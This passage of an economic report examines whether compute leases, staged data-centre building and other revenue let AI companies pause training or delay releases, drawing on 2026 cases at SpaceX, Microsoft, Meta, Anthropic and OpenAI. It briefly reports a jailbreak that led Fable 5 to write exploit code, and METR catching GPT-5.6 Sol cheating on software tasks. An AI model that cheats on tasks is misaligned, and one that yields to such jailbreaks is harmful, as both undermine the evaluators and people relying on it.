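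Because of the exit rights, the leases guarantee SpaceX much less than their total value. Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion, but if it gave notice at the first opportunity, it would owe between about $12 billion and $19 billion from December onward, depending on how the monthly fee divides between the two agreements. Google's total is about $30 billion, of which Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, estimates that about $5.5 billion is guaranteed.

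SpaceX's second-quarter accounts show the same gap. The two leases had a nominal value of about $75 billion at the time, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the agreements signed that quarter. That is close to what SpaceX would have received if both tenants had left as soon as they could.

### Rent against Grok

In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $2.56 billion, of which $1.6 billion was rent. The other $0.96 billion probably included advertising on X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025, so Grok brought in less than that. The business still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Without the rent, and with nothing else changed, it would have lost almost $2.9 billion.

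Rent grew quickly after that. In the third quarter, one customer, which SpaceX calls Customer B and Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied about $5.0 billion, or 34.5 percent, of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue. Reports in November that SpaceX earned more than half its revenue from renting out compute were slightly premature. At the full rates, Anthropic and Google would together pay about $12.1 billion a quarter, or about 56 percent of SpaceX's total revenue if everything else stayed at its third-quarter level.

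Faisal reports that Musk told employees the company was falling behind in AI, and that the money each chip earned mattered more than benchmark scores. He warned that companies that could not cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting the chips out. *Sell compute because we can't compete* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk also told engineers that "wasting GPUs" could get them fired, and that he sidelined Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator. SpaceX had not given up on AI products altogether, since it had agreed over the summer to pay $60 billion for Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

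The June share sale may have influenced this change more than pressure from outside shareholders, who did not force it on Musk. He was due to hold about 82 percent of the votes after the sale. SpaceX hoped to raise about $75 billion, and the leases gave its AI business a large new source of revenue weeks before investors had to decide what it was worth. Alderson notes that Google already owned a significant stake in SpaceX, and that Musk was in a legal battle with OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. The rents may therefore overstate what an owner without such connections could charge. But Alderson also thinks the chip shortage was real, and compares xAI to a real estate investment trust, a company that owns buildings and earns income from rent.

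### Stopping without idle chips

SpaceX kept its chips in use by renting them to rival labs, whereas the critics' argument that a pause is expensive assumes that the owner's chips sit idle while its bills continue. On the final June terms, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or roughly $5.27 per chip per hour. Google's rate works out to about $11.46, probably because it was renting newer chips.

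In the loss formula, these rents count as income from redeployment, and they can be large enough to turn the loss from a training pause into a gain. The training half of the one-gigawatt cluster held about 380,000 H100s. Renting them out at Anthropic's June rate would bring in about $1.5 billion a month, so an owner with a tenant ready would lose money by continuing to train unless the run was worth more than that. Electricity would hardly change this comparison, since Alderson estimates that power for Colossus 1 costs about 1 percent of the rent.

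In May, staff at the American securities regulator asked SpaceX whether its business substantially depended on its contract with Anthropic, because companies must publish such contracts. SpaceX's lawyers answered that either side could leave, and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers given the shortage". SpaceX had a reason to argue this, since it did not want to publish the contract, but other customers do seem to have been interested. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, and Musk said in November that Google wanted more.

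Leasing can also make a pause harder to reverse. SpaceX cannot take back the chips it has promised to Anthropic until the spring of 2027, whatever it decides about Grok. A lease with no early exit would be a good way for an owner to prove that it won't train on a particular cluster. In May, Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back" if compute became scarce. The amended agreements nonetheless lengthened the period before either side could give notice.

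### Where the computing power goes

An owner that leases out a training cluster reduces its own training, but whether the industry trains less depends on what the tenant would have done without the chips.

Suppose one lab stops a training run and leases the chips to a second lab, which uses them to serve customers. If the second lab would otherwise have moved the same number of its own chips from training to serving, the lease lets it keep those chips on training, and total training does not change. If it would otherwise have turned customers away, total training falls and more people use its models.

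Anthropic's behavior in the spring of 2026 points toward the second case, at least at first. Before the lease, it had restricted subscribers' use at peak hours, and Alderson writes that the new capacity let it lift those limits. Google Cloud also described its lease as "bridge capacity" to meet demand for its business agents. But Anthropic was spending most of its compute budget on training and research. Without the SpaceX chips, it would have faced growing pressure to move some of its own chips to paying customers. The revenue it earned on the SpaceX chips also helps pay for its next models.

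A clause that limited the tenant to serving models would not solve the problem, because the tenant could serve models on the leased chips and train on its own. The owner would have to ask for a limit on everything the tenant does, and a competitor with other suppliers would probably refuse.

This matters less if the owner wants to stop only because of a problem with its own model, such as weak security or a test it does not understand. Leasing the chips to a more careful lab might then even make things safer. If the owner is worried about how fast the whole field is moving, the lease achieves little, and the chips may go to a lab that can do more with them. In May, xAI had a handful of pretraining researchers, while Anthropic was about to use much more of SpaceX's clusters than it had planned.

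The rental market makes it easier for owners to stop using a cluster, but high rents also encourage them to sink money into new ones. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of compute in mid-2026. S&P Global (2026) reports that SpaceX was aiming for up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for AI by the end of 2027, and that 15 was more realistic. At the $15 billion per gigawatt assumed earlier for buildings and power equipment, 15 gigawatts would cost about $225 billion, excluding chips. SpaceX may build for less, but its tenants' firm commitments would still cover only a small part of the cost.

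### What an hour of research costs

Research on idle chips costs an owner little more than electricity, but with a tenant waiting, each hour costs the rent the owner turns down. Suppose a safety team wants 10,000 H100s for a month:

| The chips would otherwise | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|
| Stand idle | About $0.6 million, for electricity |
| Go to a tenant at Anthropic's June rate | About $38 million |
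| Go to a tenant at Google's rate, if they were newer chips | About $84 million |

Economists would say that the higher figures are the true cost of the work, and that the owner should know them. A company with many customers already has to choose between research and revenue, because every chip its researchers use could be earning money. xAI had weaker demand, so much of that cost was hypothetical until other labs rented its clusters.

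Safety research competes poorly with rental income for chips, since much of its benefit goes to people outside the company. A manager who ranks projects by revenue per chip, as Musk asked staff to do, would put it near the bottom. The project Musk is known to have sidelined was a consumer product, so there is no evidence so far that SpaceX cut safety work to raise revenue per chip. But an engineer who fears being fired for wasting chips would hesitate to run a long experiment that might find nothing.

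### If the other labs stop too

SpaceX can avoid this pressure by renting out its clusters, but only if other companies want chips when it does not. If the leading labs paused training together, each would have many spare chips of its own, and Anthropic could serve many more customers without renting from SpaceX.

Anthropic would probably drop its SpaceX leases early. It says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, expects the SpaceX leases to be the first it drops, whether or not there is a pause. AMD is due to supply Anthropic with a first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, when the exit dates in the SpaceX leases arrive. The replacement capacity could be late, however. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, or carry termination rights.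 Musk said in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose only business is AI data centers. He had an interest in saying so, because SpaceX would have fewer competitors, but bond prices that autumn supported his claim.

The notice period would protect SpaceX through a short pause. If every lab stopped training for 90 days and SpaceX's tenants gave notice on the first day, they would still owe rent for all 90 days, about $12 billion in total at full rates. An owner that had not leased its chips before the pause would have no such income.

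Smaller customers could take some of the chips. If a few large labs coordinated a pause, banks, universities and smaller AI companies would still want compute, and the labs' own customers would still be using existing models. But smaller customers mostly want chips in small groups, and SpaceX was already cutting its rents for small groups in November.

Ignoring staff and upkeep, rents would have to fall by well over 90 percent before an owner saved money by switching its chips off. A smaller fall would still cut the owner's income quickly, because a tenant that can leave in 90 days can also demand a new price. If rents fell by a quarter, SpaceX would receive about $1 billion a month less from the Anthropic and Google leases.

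Lower rents would also make it cheaper for SpaceX to train Grok and do its own research, including safety research. In a shortage, SpaceX can make money by stopping training and renting out its chips, but in a glut, the best remaining use for them may be another large training run.

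## Microsoft and Meta: delay before and after the money is spent

SpaceX needed tenants because its own AI products earned too little to pay for its clusters. Microsoft and Meta pay for most of their computing power with revenue from older businesses, which are software and cloud services for Microsoft and advertising for Meta. Neither depends on a new model to pay its bills, so both should find it easier to delay than OpenAI or Anthropic would. Microsoft dropped data center projects in early 2025, before the money was spent. Meta released several models and products late, after it had paid for the chips.

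### Microsoft's retreat from leases

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen noticed that Microsoft was backing out of data center deals. Gizmodo reports that, according to the analysts, Microsoft had canceled US leases for a couple of hundred megawatts, moved much of its foreign spending to the United States, and was turning fewer of its preliminary agreements, called "statements of qualification", into leases. Babu's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reports that a month later the analysts' count had grown to two gigawatts of projects abandoned in the United States and Europe over six months. The analysts blamed an oversupply relative to Microsoft's forecast of demand, but mainly a decision not to support more training for OpenAI.

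Microsoft confirmed part of this in April. Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's cloud operations, said that "we are slowing or pausing some early-stage projects" (Fortune, 2025). One was in Ohio. The company kept its plan to spend about $80 billion on data centers that year. It had already paused the later phases of a large site in Wisconsin in December 2024. Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, thought the episode was business as usual, since Microsoft had never officially signed many of the leases (Data Center Dynamics, 2025). If he was right, dropping those leases cost Microsoft very little.

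Satya Nadella gave a fuller explanation in November 2025, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel said that SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts by 2028, but cut its forecast to about nine and a half after the pause. Nadella's main reason was that Microsoft did not want to become the host for a single customer, which would have been OpenAI. He also did not want to "get stuck for four or five years of depreciation on one generation" of chips. Each new Nvidia generation needs different power and cooling, so a building designed for one may not suit the next. A network laid out for one kind of model could lose its value if researchers found a better model design. Some capacity also had to be in Europe or Asia, where the law limits where customers'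 data can go.

None of these reasons concerns safety. Microsoft's caution also did little to slow the industry, because other companies took the sites. Babu reports that Google stepped in abroad and Meta in the United States, and Dylan Patel adds Oracle. Patel told Nadella that Microsoft had created a large new competitor in Oracle by refusing this business. Nadella replied that hosting one model company for a limited period made no sense for Microsoft. Oracle accepted the risk and had to borrow heavily to do so, which moved OpenAI's training capacity from a company that could wait to one that urgently needed the revenue.

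### The value of waiting

Nadella's reasoning follows a well-known economic argument that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They showed that a company should not simply build whenever the expected value exceeds the cost if it cannot undo the investment, does not know how it will turn out, and could decide later. Building now gives up the chance to learn something first, and the company should count that lost chance as a cost.

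Suppose that in 2025 a company is considering a one-gigawatt site that costs $50 billion. The site will be worth $80 billion if demand for AI is strong and $30 billion if it is weak, and the two are equally likely. Its expected value is $55 billion, so building now gains $5 billion on average. If the company could learn the level of demand before building, it would build only if demand was strong, gaining $30 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, or $15 billion on average. The $10 billion improvement equals the chance of weak demand (one half) multiplied by the loss that waiting avoids ($20 billion), so it does not depend on how much the site is worth when demand is strong.

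Waiting has a price as well, because a site that opens late misses part of the demand. Suppose the company needs the site by 2029, will learn about demand only in 2028, and loses $10 billion of the strong-demand value for each year the site is late. The choice then depends on how long the site takes to build (the sums ignore interest):

| Time to build | Opening date if the company waits for the news | Value if demand is strong | Average gain from waiting | Average gain from committing in 2025 |
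|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2029 | $80 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Three years | 2031 | $60 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Four years | 2032 | $50 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |

The company should clearly wait if the build takes one year, but if it takes four, the company has to commit before it knows anything. Large clusters are moving toward the longer build times in this table. Epoch AI estimates that renting a modest number of chips takes almost no time, while building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years and building one for $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. A new chip factory, which the industry would need if spending rose much further, takes four to five years. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI adds about a year of delay for every tenfold increase in spending, though it thinks the true figure could be much smaller.

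Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the growth of computing power, because investors would prefer to see the returns from each expansion before paying for the next, and longer construction would make them wait longer. The contracts of 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers partly responded by committing earlier, as Anthropic did with its long power contracts.

A company can reduce the problem by building in stages. Suppose $15 billion of the $50 billion pays for buildings and power, which take three or four years, and $35 billion pays for chips, which arrive within a year. The company commits the $15 billion in 2025 and decides about the chips in 2028. If demand is strong, it buys them and gains $30 billion. If demand is weak, the full site would be worth only $30 billion, less than the chips cost, so the company leaves the building empty and loses $15 billion. On average it gains $7.5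 billion. When construction takes three years or more, this is better than either committing to everything at the start or waiting for news about demand before building. If the company could rent out the empty building for $5 billion, the average gain would be $10 billion.

The news that arrives in 2028 could also be a failed safety test or a new law. A company that has not bought its chips can respond without wasting $35 billion, but one that has bought them will run them as long as they earn more than their electricity costs. A developer that seriously expected to pause would therefore build less and buy later, even if it cared only about profit. But it would count only the harm it expected to suffer itself, so it would probably be less cautious than outsiders would want.

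Staging works only if the buildings are ready before the chips arrive. On another podcast that autumn, Nadella said that Microsoft was no longer short of chips but of powered buildings to plug them into. Chips in a warehouse lose value about as fast as switched-off chips, so Microsoft was already paying for a small, unplanned pause.

Steady buying also makes it easier to slow down. Nadella told the two Patels that he wanted to add some of each chip generation every year, so that after five years Microsoft would have a balanced mix of ages. A company that spreads $35 billion of chip purchases evenly over five years can save $7 billion by skipping a year, which shrinks its fleet by a fifth. A company that bought the whole $35 billion at once has no purchases to skip until the chips wear out.

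### What Microsoft did in 2026

Microsoft later expanded, spending $45.2 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). That quarter's spending was more than half of its 2025 data center plan. About three-quarters of the money went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors. By the time of the Patel interview, Microsoft was also building several of its largest data centers around Milwaukee, in the state where it had paused work a year earlier.

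In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its forecast of capital spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, explains that Microsoft did so because some outside suppliers of AI chips would deliver in the first half of 2027 instead of 2026. A cut caused by late deliveries does not show that Microsoft had become more cautious, and the company expected its spending to speed up again once the capacity arrived.

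These suppliers are the neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. After turning down sites of its own, Microsoft signed deals with the neoclouds IREN, Nebius and Lambda in late 2025. Nadella said he was happy to lease where others were already building and Microsoft could see the demand. Renting late probably cost more per chip than building early would have, but it let Microsoft wait until it knew how many chips it needed.

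The neoclouds carry much of the risk that Microsoft avoids. Bloomberg and CNBC reported in November 2026 that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with them, though it had not decided which suppliers to drop. CNBC also reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment at IREN's site, which delayed part of the opening until January or February. IREN moved its annual revenue target from the end of 2026 into early 2027, citing a design revision by a customer it did not name. According to Bloomberg, Microsoft was also winding down its use of Oracle's AI cloud after letting a deal expire. When a contract expires, the customer can leave for any reason, including a safety pause, but the supplier may still owe years of rent on the building.

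Microsoft could afford any of these choices. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cash flow comfortably beat expectations in the autumn, while rising costs were pushing some rivals to raise more money from investors. But Nadella gave little sign that he would leave capacity unused for long. He told the two Patels that "the rate of monetization is what will then allow us to keep funding". He treats research computing as a budget that Microsoft sets in advance, like other research spending, and expects the rest of its computing to follow demand. So a late model would disrupt Microsoft's plans less than a fall in cloud sales.

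### Hyperion and the price of leaving

Meta's largest site, Hyperion in Louisiana, shows that an owner can gain some of the same freedom after construction has begun. In October 2025 Meta formed a $27 billion joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. Converge Digest reports that the funds put in $7 billion in cash and own 80 percent, while Meta keeps 20 percent. The venture also sold debt to the bond manager PIMCO and others. Meta contributed the land and the unfinished buildings and received $3 billion in cash, recovering part of a cost that would otherwise have been sunk.

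The venture will own the campus and lease all of it to Meta. Meta announced four-year leases with options to extend. Large technology companies usually sign for at least ten years, according to Bisnow. Investors would not normally lend against such a short lease on a building in rural Louisiana, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves in the first 16 years and certain conditions are met, it must make a capped payment that depends on what the campus is worth at the time.

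Suppose, with invented figures, that Meta guarantees the campus will be worth $20 billion when it leaves, and that its payment cannot exceed $12 billion. If the campus is worth $22 billion, Meta pays nothing. If it is worth $14 billion, Meta pays $6 billion. If it is worth only $5 billion, Meta pays the $12 billion limit and the investors lose the remaining $3 billion. An ordinary ten-year tenant that left after four years would owe six more years of rent, minus whatever it could earn from subletting.

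Leaving therefore costs Meta more when fewer companies want the building. If Meta alone lost interest in large models during a shortage, it might pay nothing to leave. If every developer paused together for long enough to empty many data centers, Hyperion's value would fall and Meta would owe the most. The guarantee also wouldn't help Meta pause for a few months, because Meta can leave only when a lease ends. For a building that opens in 2029, the first chance to leave would come in 2033.

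The arrangement covers only buildings, power, cooling and cables. Hyperion is due to hold two gigawatts of AI computing at first, and its chips would cost about $70 billion at the $35 billion per gigawatt assumed earlier. Meta will have to pay for those separately, so the flexible part of the project is less than a third of the total. Meta would still save most of the money if it stopped buying chips before the halls were full, as at the staged site in the example.

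### Meta's late models

Meta had much less trouble with its buildings than with its models:

| What was late | Original date | What happened | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth, a large model | 2025 | Meta never formally released it | Engineers could not improve it enough |
| Avocado, a large model | Mid-March 2026 | Meta put it off to May or June | It trailed the best rival models |
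| Developer access to the model Muse Spark | April 2026 | Meta moved it to May, then June | Software bugs and missing infrastructure |
| Muse, a personal AI agent | Not public | Meta held it back for several months | Safety and security |

The first of these comes from 鲍's *再度推迟发布，Meta继续在“AI泥潭”挣扎*, which mainly retells a Wall Street Journal report on the third. Avocado scored between Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, according to Reuters. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* (2026) reports that it was weaker than the best rival models at reasoning, programming and writing. Meta's leaders discussed temporarily licensing Gemini but made no decision. A company that can license a rival's model can keep its products running while its own model is late.

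Meta released Muse Spark in April, about a month after the Avocado report, and Spark may have been Avocado under its public name. Meta's shares rose 6.5 percent that day, according to Peers in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*, though the whole market was up. Outside developers still had no launch date in early June, two months after Meta's chief AI officer had promised access soon, according to Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026). In October Meta released Muse Wonder, as Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called it the company's first frontier model.

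Behemoth is the most telling case for the theory that people keep investing in a project because of what they have already spent on it. Meta dropped the model even though most of its training cost was already sunk, as with the nearly finished plane in Arkes and Blumer's questionnaire. But Meta continued the larger project, spending billions of dollars on a new research team and raising its capital spending plan for 2026 from between $115 billion and $135 billion in January to between $135 billion and $145 billion in October. That could be escalation at the level of the whole company, though growth in advertising would also explain it.

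### How Meta could afford to wait

Meta's advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The other $1.54 billion covered everything else, including headsets, so direct sales of AI models brought in less than that. Even if a three-month delay had eliminated the whole $1.54 billion, Meta would have lost only about 2 percent of its revenue. Anthropic has no comparable source of other revenue, because it sells little besides its models.

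Meta also had other uses for the chips. It uses AI to decide which advertisements and posts its 3.6 billion daily users see, and these systems need large numbers of chips whether or not a new chatbot is ready. Advertising revenue was 26 percent higher than a year earlier. Meta does not publish how it divides its chips between advertising and research, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing capacity the late models left idle. The amount was probably very small, since a company that delays a weak model usually spends more computing power trying to improve it, and Meta was already planning Avocado's successor, codenamed Watermelon.

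But Meta did expect to have spare capacity. In April Zuckerberg told investors that selling excess computing power through a cloud business was a definite option. Bloomberg reported on July 1 that Meta was building one, although The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) notes that the plans could still change. Zuckerberg confirmed a week later that Meta was exploring the idea, as Dina (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg*. Meta's shares had fallen more than 5 percent in April when it announced higher spending, but they rose more than 10 percent on the Bloomberg report. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent chips to Meta, fell more than 10 percent. Investors wanted the chips to earn money and did not seem to care much whether it came from Meta's own models. If Meta rented chips to other labs, it would face the same difficulty as SpaceX,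 whose leases limit how soon it can take its chips back.

Meta was also becoming less free to delay a model. It spent $34.91 billion on capital projects in the third quarter and had negative free cash flow of $2.12 billion, compared with positive free cash flow of $10.63 billion a year earlier. Its operations still produced almost $33 billion in cash, so it could recover quickly by buying fewer chips. A $9.89 billion legal settlement may have made the quarter look worse than usual. Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which would let it raise money without weakening existing shareholders' control. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so investors cannot force him to release a delayed model.

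A company with a profitable business and other uses for its chips can therefore tolerate model delays of at least several months. Sunk spending on clusters did not force Meta to release Behemoth or to ship Avocado on time. The critics' argument applies much better to companies that depend on models for nearly all their revenue, though Meta may face a different form of it, pressure to find some paying use for every chip.

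### Delay for quality and delay for safety

Most of Meta's delays were for commercial reasons. A delay costs the same whatever the reason, so Meta's record is fair evidence that it could afford to wait several months for safety, but weaker evidence that it would choose to.

A company that delays a model because it is too weak gives up little, since few customers would have paid for it. Safety concerns are more likely with a very strong model, when a release would bring in the most money and rivals are close behind. R is therefore small in the first case and large in the second. Meta also gains from improving a weak model, whereas much of the benefit of preventing, say, a cyberattack on a hospital goes to people who have never used Meta's products.

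The commercial delays also affected only release. Meta kept training throughout, and its record doesn't show what would happen if it had to stop a large run with no successor to move on to.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, is the best evidence of a delay for safety. In September 2026, when other chief executives were calling for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had already delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. "We just did it as part of our day-to-day work," he said in the post, quoted in Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). He argued that labs have their own reasons to be careful, because people won't use agents that work against them and companies are liable for the harm their models cause.

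Zuckerberg was arguing against a coordinated slowdown, so he had a reason to present the delay favorably, and he gave no details of the problems Meta fixed. His argument is fairly convincing for an agent that acts on behalf of its users. If it leaked their messages or spent their money, they would leave, and Meta would lose far more advertising revenue than it could earn from the agent. His argument is less convincing for a model that serves its users well but helps some of them harm other people. Lawsuits might make Meta pay for part of that harm, but usually long after the release, and only if the victims could trace it to the model.

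## Frontier models held back or restricted in 2026

Most of Meta's late models were too weak to earn much. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back finished models that customers were eager to buy, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the government stepped in. These cases are a more direct test of the critics' argument, because the training cost was already sunk and releasing the models would have brought in money immediately.

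| Model | Restriction began | General release | Who decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Never, though a safeguarded successor followed on June 9 | Anthropic | Misuse in cyberattacks |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12 | Returned on July 1 | US Commerce Department | A way around its safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Cybersecurity |
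| Stronger models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Not public | None by late November | The companies | Hard to control in tests |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and risks. It was Anthropic's first model card for a model it was not putting on the market.

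Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which let a group of companies and other organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to fix important software before attackers found the flaws. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was a member and also offered the model to approved customers. Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software came first, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

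The company wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous answers, and it planned to test them first on a less risky Opus model. Software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the approved users, found the security risks credible and thought restricting access was a reasonable trade for giving defenders more time.

Later in the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to the model any further, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Officials feared that the model would fall into the wrong hands and doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve more customers and the government at the same time. The White House had no specific legal power to block a release, so Anthropic could have refused, though that might have worsened an already poor relationship. But Anthropic had decided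 against general release before the request.

The wait for a model of this class lasted about two months, until Anthropic released a successor on June 9. It came in two versions that share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available for anyone to buy, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that this is less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

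Anthropic's revenue grew while it held back its best model, Mythos Preview. Its published results imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, when most customers could buy only its weaker models for all but a few days. Chips were already scarce, so serving Mythos Preview to a new customer would have meant taking chips away from another, and Anthropic gave up at most the difference between what the two would have paid. The successor was ready within two months, so there is no sign that holding the model back slowed training.

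### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Three days after the June launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both new models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, without details of the security concern. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, were still available.

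The government was reacting to work by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the tests on older and cheaper models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that they could write the same code. It called the jailbreak minor, a conclusion it had an obvious interest in reaching. But Amazon also had a financial reason to want Fable 5 on sale, since it expects at least $110 billion from Anthropic by 2036, and its researchers still looked for weaknesses in the model.

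The government relaxed the order in stages, first letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, counts around 100 companies and agencies in this group and notes that their foreign employees could also use the model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, after 18 days.

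To get the ban lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and a significant amount of computing power for testing. The additional blocking and the commitments to the government continued after the ban ended.

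Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. It also repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear rules. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

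### GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

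OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 on June 26 with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the government the model for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then examined the model. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The government cleared a wider launch, which was delayed by 13 days. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) dates the launch to July 9.

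OpenAI publicly supported the tests but opposed the process. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the company did not want government approval of customers to become the long-term default. The newsletter also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, caught GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the series, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be catching the model's misbehavior. The government's stated concern was cyberattacks, and the cheating is not among the reported reasons for the delay.

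### Dean Ball's argument

On June 26 Willison (2026) reprinted part of an essay by Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI. Ball argued that the restrictions threatened the industry's finances in two ways:

- **Training costs.** Developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months when it is widely available and still among the best. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay" cuts into that period.
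- **Data centers.** The companies building them assume that American AI services can sell almost anywhere in the world. Nobody would build a $100 billion data center to serve the 100 or so companies that the government approves.

Ball had an interest in the outcome. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* describes his move to the company to build a frontier AI policy team. He was writing against government restrictions, but his reasoning also supports critics of infrastructure spending, because a developer with only a few months to earn its money back would resist any delay, including one its own safety staff requested.

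A finished model's training cost is sunk, so it is no reason to release the model. Ball's argument is stronger for the decision to train the next model, because a developer that expects long delays will expect to earn less from that model.

The cost of a delay also depends on whether rivals have to wait. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month for the four months before a rival matches it, or $2 billion in total. If only this company delays its release by a month, it earns $1.5 billion. If the rival's model is also a month late, the company still earns $2 billion, but a month later.

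In the summer of 2026, 30 days passed between the launch of Fable 5 and the general release of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic could sell Fable 5 for only 11 of them. Without any restrictions, OpenAI might have released GPT-5.6 generally on June 26, and Anthropic would have had 17 days of sales before then. The restrictions on the two models together therefore shortened Anthropic's lead by about six days, although Fable 5 was off the market for 18. This estimate assumes that OpenAI would not have staggered the release anyway.

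A lead of 17 days is much shorter than the few months Ball had in mind, but other evidence fits his account better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) advised readers to assume that rival frontier models were at most a few months behind. If the White House was right to call GPT-5.6 Mythos-like, OpenAI took less than three months to catch up with Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* doubted that the models were that close.

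Prices also fell by more than 60 percent in about seven months, even as the model improved. Mythos Preview cost more than $20 per million input tokens in April, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a price of $8 for the November version. Anthropic's profit margin may not have shrunk if its costs fell as fast, but a developer that waits half a year to sell a model should expect a much lower price for it.

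Chinese developers were not subject to the American restrictions. Mowshowitz estimated in June that they were roughly nine months behind, so a two-month delay on every American release would cut the lead to seven months, which he thought was still enough. He also argued that the first few weeks of a delay do little to set companies back, because they need that time for other pre-launch work.

### Revenue during and after the restrictions

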